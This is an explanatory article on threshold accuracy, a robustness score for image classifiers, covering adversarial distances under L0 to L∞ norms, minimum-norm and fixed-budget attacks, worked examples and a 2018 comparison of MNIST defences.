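# Threshold accuracy: scoring a classifier by how far its inputs must be changed to fool it

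## Adversarial examples and how their size is measured

Threshold accuracy measures a classifier's robustness. It is the percentage of test samples that the classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change within a set limit. Researchers use it mostly for neural networks that classify images. The score is based on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed to make a classifier mislabel them after it labeled the originals correctly.

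An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel is one number between 0 (black) and 1 (white) in a greyscale picture, and three numbers in a colour picture. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final function, softmax, then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "panda", "gibbon" and "nematode" become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest number. Papers usually report that number as the network's confidence, but a network with an output of 0.66 is not necessarily right 66% of the time.

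An image made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one answer. A decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet, which is where the top two logits tie. Moving an image across a boundary changes the classifier's answer, even if a person can't see the difference.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that changes too small to see could alter a network's prediction. In a much-reproduced example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image network, classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every number in the image, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and moved it by 0.007 in that direction.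 The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. After GoogLeNet converts pixel values to its own scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

Many definitions of an adversarial example require the change to the input to be small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, reserves the term for natural-looking inputs that result from a small perturbation. For threshold accuracy, it is easier to leave size out of the definition, because the threshold sets which changes count as small.

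Three public image collections recur in this work. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes, including ships and frogs. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Four ways to measure a change

The change δ is the new image minus the original, pixel by pixel. A norm is a rule that turns δ into a single size. If we raise the first pixel of the four-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4) by 0.3 and lower the third by 0.1, then δ = (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0). The four common norms give this δ four different sizes.

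| Norm | What it measures | Formula | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of altered pixels | number of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | 2 |
| L1 | summed change | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | √0.10 ≈ 0.316 |
| L∞ | largest change to any single value | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.3 |

L1 and L2 are cases of the general formula $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0 is not a true norm, because doubling a change doubles the other three sizes but does not change the number of altered pixels. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. They do not judge which norm is best, and they note that none perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

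A limit of 0.3 allows a different amount of change in each norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and an L∞ limit of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.3. Changing them all by 0.3 gives an L2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 and an L1 size of about 235. If the change is spread evenly over the image, an L2 limit of 0.3 allows only about 0.011 per pixel, and an L1 limit of 0.3 allows about 0.0004. An L0 limit of 0.3 allows no change, because L0 counts the changed pixels and changing even one gives a size of 1.

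The L∞ size of a change never exceeds its L2 size, which never exceeds its L1 size, so a classifier that withstands every L∞ change up to 0.3 also withstands every L2 change up to 0.3. The reverse does not hold, because the L2 size of a change to an MNIST image can be up to 28 times its L∞ size. Researchers therefore choose a separate limit for each norm. For MNIST, *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used limits of 1.5 for L2, 0.3 for L∞ and 12 pixels for L0. For CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses reference limits of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for L∞.

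### The distance to the nearest mistake

The adversarial distance of a sample is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. For an image x with true class y and a classifier C, it is the solution of a minimisation problem:

$$d_p(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. If the classifier is already wrong about x, then δ = 0 qualifies and the distance is 0. If a search finds no adversarial example, the distance is infinite by convention. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead uses the smallest change that alters the predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was right. The two quantities are equal for samples that the classifier gets right.

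For a linear classifier the problem has an exact solution, at least if one ignores the limits on pixel values. Suppose there are two classes and the answer depends on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. To reach the decision boundary, where f is zero, the change has to cancel f(x) exactly, so w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality caps how much a change of a given size can achieve:

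$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|\delta\|_p \, \|w\|_q , \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

The q-norm here is the dual of the p-norm. The dual of L∞ is L1, the dual of L1 is L∞, and L2 is its own dual. Substituting |f(x)| for |w·δ| and dividing gives a floor under the size of any successful change:

$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q} .$$

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show that some change attains this lower bound for every p from 1 to infinity, so the right-hand side equals the adversarial distance. The smallest such change depends on the norm. In L2, it is the perpendicular from x to the boundary. In L∞, it moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. In L1, it changes only the pixel with the largest weight.

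For the same four-pixel image, with w = (2, −1, 2, 4) and b = −1.2, f(x) = 0.4 − 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.9. The weights have an L1 norm of 9, an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 4, so the adversarial distance is 0.9/9 = 0.1 in L∞, 0.9/5 = 0.18 in L2 and 0.9/4 = 0.225 in L1. The L∞ distance can be checked by shifting each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers f. The image becomes (0.1, 1.0, 0.4, 0.3), for which f is exactly 0, and any further shift in the same direction changes the predicted class. The formula does not cover L0, but changing one pixel is enough here, because turning the fourth pixel black lowers f by 1.6.

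The change in the table, by contrast, raises f from 0.9 to 1.3. Its L2 size of 0.316 is well above the adversarial distance of 0.18, but the classifier's answer stays the same because the change moves f in the wrong direction.

The formula also helps explain the panda example. If the weights have an average magnitude m, their L1 norm is mn, and the L∞ distance is |f(x)|/(mn). For a given f(x), this distance shrinks as the number of pixels n grows. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness, with many tiny changes adding up to one large change in the output. Their logistic regression model, a linear classifier for telling threes from sevens in MNIST, misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% after the worst L∞ change of size 0.25.

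### Why neural networks allow only estimates

Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed combination of units that are on and off, the whole network is linear, and a version of the formula above applies. But N units have 2^N such combinations, and the nearest part of the boundary may belong to any combination that some image can produce. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

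Their solver, also named Reluplex, finds exact distances, but only for very small networks. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), it could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 5 input units and 300 hidden units. Solvers have improved since, but the worst case remains hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that adding a little random noise to a network's weights is not guaranteed to make hard instances easy, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. The theorem concerns worst-case networks, so typical trained networks may still be easier.

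In practice, researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. If the attack finds one of size 0.05, the adversarial distance is at most 0.05. If it finds none, adversarial examples may still exist. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on the distance, while a lower bound requires a proof. Any error in the upper bound makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

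In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much an attack overestimates the minimum distance on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of the 9 wrong labels on each of 10 images, they ran a strong attack and then used Reluplex to find the true minimum to within 0.001. The exact search finished in 38 of the 90 cases under L∞ and in only 6 under L1. In the 38 L∞ cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038. The average gap was about 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. These 38 cases also had smaller distances than the rest (the attack's average over all 90 was 0.063), so the 12% may not hold for the harder cases, let alone for large networks.

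A weak attack can overestimate the change needed by much more. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran two attacks on the same small MNIST network and measured the L2 size of each change relative to the L2 size of the image. The average was 1.0 for the one-step method from the panda example and 0.2 for their own attack.

### Kinds of attack

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and so yields a distance for each sample. One such attack, DeepFool, replaces the network near the current image with a linear approximation, uses the linear formula to move the image to the approximate boundary, and repeats this until the model's answer changes. It is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the true minimum. The Carlini and Wagner attack instead minimises the size of the change plus a penalty, c·g(x′), where x′ is the changed image. For a chosen wrong class, g is the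 amount by which the highest other logit exceeds that class's logit, or zero if no other logit is higher. Raising c makes the attack more likely to succeed but tends to produce a larger change, so the attack tries several values.

With a fixed-budget attack, the researcher first chooses the permitted size ε and learns only whether the search succeeded within it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by ε in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever it goes beyond ε. AutoAttack, now a standard tool, runs four attacks in sequence at one ε and, as Scionis and colleagues point out, returns no distance for the individual sample. Testing another ε means running it again, whereas a single set of minimum-norm distances can be used for every ε. Scionis and colleagues did, however, turn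 a strong fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by reducing ε after each success and increasing it after each failure.

The attacks described so far all use gradients, the rates at which the network's output changes with each pixel, and computing these normally requires access to the network's weights. Some defences make the gradients useless without moving the decision boundary, so a gradient attack fails even though an adversarial example lies close by. Decision-based attacks avoid this problem because they use only the model's final answers. The Pointwise Attack of Schott and colleagues, made for L0, adds random black and white pixels until the model errs. It then goes through the altered pixels, restores each one to its original value if the model still errs afterwards, and stops when it can restore no more.

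Score-based attacks and transfer attacks fall between these. Score-based attacks estimate gradients from small differences in the model's output scores, while transfer attacks compute a change on a substitute network and try it on the target. Schott and colleagues found that no single attack was best against every model. They ran every attack that applied and kept the smallest distance found for each sample.

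## How threshold accuracy is computed, and how it differs from accuracy under attack

Threshold accuracy turns a list of adversarial distances into one percentage. For N test samples and a chosen norm p, it is the share of samples whose distance is greater than the threshold t:

$$A_p(t) = \frac{100\%}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, d_p(x_i) > t \,\right] .$$

The symbol 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) call this score threshold accuracy in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*. Scionis and colleagues use the same formula but call the result robust accuracy. The two names refer to the same quantity if the distances are exact, but in practice they rarely are.

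### Conventions

N includes every test sample, even those the classifier gets wrong before any alteration. Those samples have distance 0 and fail at every threshold, so the score at t = 0 equals clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered samples. Raising t can only lower the score.

A sample on which the attack fails has infinite distance and passes at every threshold. This convention favours the model. If a programming error makes the attack fail on every image, threshold accuracy equals clean accuracy at every threshold, so researchers need separate evidence that the attack works.

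A sample whose distance is exactly t counts as a failure, because the formula requires a distance greater than t. Published definitions don't always state this condition correctly. Saralajew and colleagues describe the score as the percentage of adversarial examples with a distance of at most t, which is literally the share of samples lost, but their results show that they mean the share that remains. For instance, under a Gaussian blur attack, their ordinary convolutional network has a median L2 distance of 6.4 and a score of 99% at t = 1.5, where the share lost would be about 1%.

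A distance rarely equals the threshold exactly when distances can take any value, but ties are common in L0, where distances are whole numbers. With a limit of 12 pixels, an adversarial example that alters exactly 12 pixels counts against the model. This rule also matters for fixed-budget attacks, which often make changes of exactly the maximum size, ε. Counting only changes smaller than ε would miss many successful attacks.

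Because attacks only estimate the distance, the score comes in two versions. The version for a single attack uses the distances from that attack alone. The worst-case version first takes, for each sample, the smallest distance that any attack found:

$$d^*(x_i) = \min_{a} \, d_a(x_i) .$$

It then applies the same formula to these minima. It has to take each sample's minimum before counting, because different attacks may succeed on different samples.

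### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs two L2 attacks, A and B, on ten test images and obtains these distances:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | ∞ |
| Attack B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

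The classifier gets sample 1 wrong without any attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. At t = 1.5, five of attack A's distances (samples 6 to 10) exceed the threshold, which gives a threshold accuracy of 50%. Six of attack B's distances do, which gives 60%. In the bottom row, only the distances for samples 7 to 10 exceed the threshold, so the worst-case score is 40%.

The worst-case score is lower than either single score because only attack A fools the classifier within the limit on samples 4 and 5, and only attack B does so on sample 6. Attack A's distance for sample 5 is exactly 1.5, which counts as a failure. If it counted as a pass, attack A's score would rise to 60% and the worst-case score to 50%.

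The same distances yield two other common summaries:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold accuracy at t = 1.5 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Median adversarial distance | 1.55 | 1.95 | 1.4 |
| Success rate among correctly classified samples | 4/9 ≈ 44% | 3/9 ≈ 33% | 5/9 ≈ 56% |

The median adversarial distance is the middle value of the sorted distances, or the average of the two middle values if their number is even. Schott and colleagues describe it as the size of change at which the model's accuracy is 50%. In the worst-case row, for example, half of the distances are greater than the median of 1.4. The median needs no threshold. Because the choice of threshold can bias the comparison, they report threshold accuracy beside the median only "for completeness".

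The median can also stay finite when an attack fails on some samples, as *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) points out for systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. Attack A's one failure makes its mean distance infinite but leaves its median at 1.55. The median becomes infinite only if the attack fails on about half the samples or more. The paper also proposes a score that is roughly the average of the distances up to the median. For the worst-case row, this is the mean of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3, or 0.74.

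The attack success rate is the share of samples on which the attack succeeds, but papers differ in which samples they include. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide by the samples the classifier originally got right. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide by all samples and count an existing mistake as a success at distance 0. In the example, the worst-case success rate is 5/9 by the first definition and 6/10 by the second. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives threshold accuracy only under the second definition.

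For the first definition, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the conversion:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}) .$$

With the worst-case numbers, this is 0.9 × (1 − 5/9) = 0.4. A success rate alone can mislead because accuracy under attack also depends on clean accuracy. If an attack succeeds on half of the correctly classified samples of each of two models, with clean accuracies of 96% and 60%, their accuracies under attack are 48% and 30%.

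Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also report the size of change an attack needs to reach a 90% success rate, the reverse of fixing a size and reporting how many samples the attack fools. They express this size as a mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image. For one adversarially trained network (a network trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images) that classifies photographs of vegetable seeds, the required error fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. The corresponding L2 distances are about 2.9 and 3.2. Because the required change fell by a factor of about thirty in mean squared error but rose slightly in L2 distance, a threshold is hard to interpret without its unit and the image size.

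### Which adversarial examples the evaluator rejects

"Rejecting" here can mean either that the model withstands small changes, so the attack fails, or that the evaluator discards adversarial examples whose changes are too large to count. Neither meaning refers to a model refusing to answer, as some classifiers do when an input looks suspicious.

In the example, attack A succeeds on samples 6 to 9 only with changes of 1.6 or more, so the evaluator discards these four results at t = 1.5. Dong and colleagues implement the same rule by restoring the original image whenever a minimum-norm attack returns a change larger than ε. The sample then counts as correct if the classifier classified the original correctly.

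Without this step, the measurement would be almost useless. Attack A would leave an accuracy of 10%, from the one sample on which it failed, and attack B would leave 0%. With exact distances, every classifier that ever gives more than one answer would have an accuracy of 0%, because an attacker with no size limit can replace a picture of a 3 with one that the model classifies as a 7. The new picture is an adversarial example by the definition used here, even though a person would also call it a 7. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ limit of 1 allows any replacement, as does an L2 limit of 28 for MNIST.

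Under an unlimited attack, only a classifier that always gives the same answer could keep its accuracy above zero. A program that answers "7" to every MNIST image is right on about 10% of them, and no change to an image can alter its answer. It would therefore score higher than every useful classifier.

Measured results come close to this limit. Cinà and colleagues tested attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, most of them with some defence, and list the five best attacks for each norm on each dataset. When the change to the input can be any size, 36 of these 40 entries have success rates of at least 99%. The success rate of an unlimited attack is therefore little help in judging which model is more robust, but it helps reveal a faulty attack. One attack in Foolbox, a widely used software library, succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 samples under L1 even with no limit on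 the change, which points to a problem with the search.

A threshold separates models again but loses some detail. At t = 1.5, images with distances of 1.6 and 20 both pass, while an image with a distance of 1.4 fails just like one the classifier got wrong from the start. Moving the threshold slightly can therefore change a ranking, as it did for the digit classifiers of Schott and colleagues. Curves that cover every threshold, which are common in work on photographs, keep this detail.

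### Why exact distances give robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at budget t is the percentage of samples that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change of size at most t, including no change. If the distances are exact, robust accuracy at t equals threshold accuracy at t. To prove this, we only need to check that each sample x counts in both scores or in neither.

Suppose first that d(x) > t. Then no change of size t or less makes the classifier wrong, so the sample counts toward both scores.

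Now suppose that d(x) ≤ t. The smallest successful change has size d(x), which is within the budget, so at least one permitted change makes the classifier wrong and the sample counts in neither score. This case includes samples that the classifier already gets wrong, for which d(x) = 0. Since the two scores count the same samples and divide by the same N, they are equal.

The second case assumes that a smallest successful change exists, which depends on how ties between classes are counted. In the earlier linear example, shifting every pixel by 0.1 brings f to exactly 0, which is a tie. If a tie counts as correct, that shift fails but any larger one succeeds, so there is no smallest successful shift. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) count a tie as an error, so a change succeeds if some wrong class scores at least as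 high as the true class. If the scores vary continuously with the image, a smallest successful change then exists whenever any change succeeds. If ties count as correct instead, the two accuracy scores could differ only on samples whose distance is exactly t.

Accuracy under attack, a third quantity, is the classifier's accuracy on the altered images that one particular attack produced, whereas robust accuracy covers every possible change within the budget. The formula in Dong and colleagues' paper applies the attack to all samples, including those that the classifier already gets wrong. The attack could accidentally push one of these into the correct class, which would raise the accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prevent this by attacking only the samples that the classifier originally got right, and threshold accuracy prevents it by setting the distance of existing mistakes to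 0.

### One run for every threshold

With the minimum-norm distances in the worked example, recounting the samples at each threshold gives a worst-case score of 70% at t = 1, 40% at t = 2 and 20% at t = 3. A fixed-budget attack at ε = 1.5 would show which samples can be changed to fool the classifier within that distance, but not whether sample 7 would need a change of 2.1 or 20.

Fixed-budget results partly carry over to larger budgets. An altered image that fools the model within a budget of 1.5 is also a valid adversarial example for a budget of 2. Croce and Hein point out that an evaluator can therefore start with the smallest threshold and, at each larger one, skip the samples that have already fooled the model. To obtain distances from a fixed-budget attack, Dong and colleagues run a binary search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. Each step halves the range of possible values,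 so ten runs narrow it about a thousandfold. The search is reliable only if the attack succeeds at every budget above the smallest successful one, and an imperfect attack may not.

Croce and Hein measured the difference in running time with their own minimum-norm attack, FAB. FAB builds on DeepFool, but it pulls each step towards the original image, and after every success it moves back towards that image to look for a closer adversarial example. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, five thresholds and 100 restarts, projected gradient descent (PGD) took 31,900 seconds per norm for L2 and L∞, and FAB took 12,093. The comparison did not use the shortcut of skipping lost samples. Croce and Hein say that FAB with 10 restarts, which took 1,209 seconds, would be much faster than PGD even if PGD used that shortcut.

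### Errors in one direction

Neither kind of attack can make a model look less robust than it is, provided that the software measures the changes correctly and keeps the pixels in range. Attacks give upper bounds on the distances, so every sample that truly passes the threshold also appears to pass it. Hence

$$\text{true score} \;\le\; \text{worst-case score} \;\le\; \text{lowest score from any single attack} .$$

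In the worked example, the true threshold accuracy could be anything from 0% to 40%. Adding a third attack could lower the estimate but never raise it.

The overestimate can be very large. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) compares published claims of accuracy under attack with the best later evaluations, in which other researchers ran different attacks on the same models. For defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, the claim was 99.06% on MNIST with up to 112 altered pixels, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack reduced accuracy to 3.6%. For logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, accuracy on small ImageNet pictures fell from a claimed 27.9% to 0.6%.

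This complicates comparisons between models. To save effort when comparing a new model with an established one, Scionis and colleagues suggest first testing the new model with a set of attacks that needs little computation, and rejecting it if its scores are already below the established model's scores under the full set. More attacks could only lower the new model's scores. But the established model's scores are upper limits too, and a better attack might lower them by more. A rejection therefore holds only for the attacks used, and does not prove that the established model is more robust.

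### Measured results of the two kinds of attack

Brendel and colleagues compared PGD with their own minimum-norm attack on six models. Unlike PGD, their attack starts from an image far from the original that the model already puts in another class. It uses binary search to find the decision boundary between the two images, then moves along the boundary towards the original. Gradients are more likely to be useful near the boundary, even if the defence has made them useless around the original.

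The researchers tuned the settings of every attack and used 1,000 images per model. For each model, they chose an L∞ budget intended to leave roughly 50% accuracy under the strongest attack, though the actual accuracy on two models was noticeably different. The table gives the accuracy that remained, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Model | L∞ budget | PGD | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
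| Adversarially trained, MNIST | 0.33 | 60.1% | 49.1% |
| Provable defence, MNIST | 0.15 | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Defensive distillation, MNIST | 0.1 | 32.1% | 31.2% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Logit pairing, ImageNet | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 37.0% |

The gap ranges from 0.1 to 14 percentage points. On the first model, a version of PGD with a different update rule lowered the accuracy to 53.4%, which closed more than half of the gap, so part of the gap came from the details of the search.

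Different minimum-norm attacks also give different distances. On the adversarially trained MNIST model, the median L2 distance was 3.24 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.15 with Brendel and colleagues' attack. At a threshold of 1.5, more than half of the images would pass under the first attack and fewer than half under the second.

Croce and Hein's comparison covers more thresholds and gives a more mixed result. They averaged the accuracy remaining after each attack over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five thresholds each, with 100 restarts for both attacks. Under L∞ the attacks were nearly level, with 46.1% accuracy remaining after PGD and 45.5% after FAB. FAB was much stronger under L2 (35.6%, against 44.9% for PGD) and L1 (29.5%, against 49.5%). On a reduced version of ImageNet with fewer restarts, PGD was ahead by 0.9 points under L∞ and 1.5 points under L2, and FAB was ahead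 by 2.5 points under L1.

Croce and Hein also found why PGD failed on a CIFAR-10 network with a proposed defence. PGD at ε = 8/255 left an accuracy of 90.2% because the network's logits were so far apart that the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training error, was too close to zero for the computer to represent. When they divided all the logits by a million, which doesn't change the network's answers, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with larger steps. FAB left 0.3% on the original network, since it uses differences between logits and is not affected by their scale.

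These failures come from particular searches, and a fixed-budget attack can find small distances very well. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network and scored it by how closely its distances matched the smallest found by any attack, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, the highest score was 97.6%, achieved by combining a search over ε with a version of Auto-PGD, a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size. The best attack designed to find minimum distances scored 90.8%. Under L0, a minimum-norm attack called σ-zero scored highest, at 98.4%.

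Scores depended as much on the software as on the kind of attack. On ImageNet under L∞, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code, which used a different loss function. No attack reached 100%, which supports using worst-case distances from several attacks.

Scionis and colleagues most recently compared sets of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, though one of AutoAttack's four components, FAB, is itself a minimum-norm attack. They built their sets using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, at the thresholds AutoAttack normally uses. With up to 12,000 passes per image, accuracy under the minimum-norm attacks was lower than under AutoAttack by an average of 1.5 points for L2 and 0.6 points for L1. The largest L2 gap was on an ImageNet model, which kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the minimum-norm attacks. Under L∞, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2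 points lower on average, and the minimum-norm attacks matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models.

AutoAttack also used fewer passes. Under L∞, it needed 192 per image for a model it fooled on every sample, and 6,691 for one that remained 67.8% accurate under attack. It therefore remains at least as good a choice as the minimum-norm attacks for a single L∞ threshold. The minimum-norm attacks have an advantage when an evaluator wants several thresholds or another norm.

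## Handwritten digits, 2018: a winner decided by the choice of threshold

In 2018, Schott and colleagues argued that MNIST, which many researchers considered too easy to be interesting, was still unsolved with respect to adversarial examples. They would count it as solved once a model had at least 99% accuracy on ordinary images and its adversarial examples looked to a person as if they could belong to either class. For each of six models, including two of their own, they reported the median adversarial distance and the threshold accuracy under three norms, with thresholds of 1.5 for L2, 0.3 for L∞ and 12 pixels for L0. Saralajew and colleagues adopted the same thresholds a year later. Under L∞, the model with the largest median distance is not the one with the highest threshold accuracy.

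### The six models

Two of the models serve as reference points. One is an ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN) with no defence. The other is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

The third is the Madry model, named after Aleksander Madry, whose group trained and released it using adversarial training. At every training step, projected gradient descent searches for an L∞ change of up to 0.3 that makes the network misclassify the image. The network then learns from the altered image with its correct label. Later attacks had defeated almost every other published defence, and this one was widely considered the exception. Before the comparison, the strongest known attack reduced its accuracy to 88.79% at an L∞ limit of 0.3.

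Schott and colleagues' own model is called analysis by synthesis (ABS). An ordinary network learns to go from an image to a label, whereas ABS learns to generate images of each digit. It contains ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each includes a decoder G, a network that turns a list z of eight numbers into an image. To classify an image x, the model searches, for each digit c, for the z that explains x best, and gives that digit the score

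$$\ell_c(x) = \max_{z} \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\, \|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 \; - \; K(z) \right] + C .$$

The first term penalises a poor match between the generated image and x. K(z) penalises values of z that are unusual for the digit, while σ and C are constants. The score is a lower bound on the log-probability of seeing x if the digit is c, and the classifier picks the digit with the highest score. For each digit, it tries 10,000 random values of z and improves the best one with 20 steps of gradient descent.

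The last two models, Binary CNN and Binary ABS, round every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Values up to 0.5 become 0 and higher values become 1. Binary CNN has the same architecture as the ordinary CNN but is trained on rounded images. Binary ABS is the ABS model with rounding added only at test time and its ten scores slightly reweighted.

The nearest-neighbour classifier gets 96.9% of unaltered test images right, and the other five models get between 98.5% and 99.1%. The table gives the worst-case results.

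| Model | L2 median | L2 score at 1.5 | L∞ median | L∞ score at 0.3 | L0 median | L0 score at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0% | 9 | 19% |
| Binary CNN | 0.9 | 3% | 0.34 | 64% | 11 | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 53% | 0.19 | 22% | 10 | 34% |
| Madry | 1.4 | 35% | 0.34 | 88% | 4 | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 | 39% | 0.44 | 77% | 36 | 82% |
| ABS | 2.3 | 80% | 0.23 | 8% | 22 | 78% |

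ABS has the highest score and the highest median under L2, and Binary ABS has the highest of both under L0. Under L∞, the Madry model has the highest score, but Binary ABS has the highest median.

### From 0.3 to 0.35

The medians are enough to show that the order under L∞ reverses if the threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.35. The Madry model's median distance is 0.34, so at least half of its samples fail at 0.35 and it scores at most 50%. Binary ABS's median is 0.44, so at least half of its samples pass at 0.35 and it scores at least 50%, though no more than the 77% it scored at 0.3. The two models could tie only if both scored exactly 50%. By the same argument, Binary ABS stays ahead at every threshold from 0.35 to about 0.43.

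A step of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. It lowers the Madry model's accuracy by at least 38 points and Binary ABS's by at most 27.

Schott and colleagues call the Madry model's lead an artefact of the threshold, because its training optimised it for 0.3. Training punished the network for errors on changes up to 0.3 and ignored anything larger. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, looked inside a network that they had trained in the same way. Its first layer had learned filters of the form

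$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\,(x - \varepsilon)), \qquad \alpha > 0 ,$$

where x is a pixel's value and ε is the training limit. With ε = 0.3, the filter outputs 0 for every pixel value up to 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so an attacker who can raise them by only 0.3 cannot get a signal through these filters. An attacker who can raise them by 0.35 can. A test at 0.3 therefore measures the network at the largest change that its filters still block.

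Later results suggest that the drop is even steeper. For the Madry model at a limit of 0.3, the lowest accuracy that Brendel and colleagues cite from other researchers is 88.42%. Their own minimum-norm attack left the model with 49.1% at a limit of 0.33. Accuracy is 39 points lower over a distance of 0.03, although the figures come from different attacks and part of the drop may be due to the second attack being stronger.

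Every accurate MNIST classifier must lose most of its score by the time the L∞ limit reaches 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier gives that square one answer, which is right for only about a tenth of the images. For models that are robust up to 0.3, this drop must happen between 0.3 and 0.5, so the score at a single threshold in that range mainly shows whether a model's drop has already begun.

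### What rounding the pixels achieves

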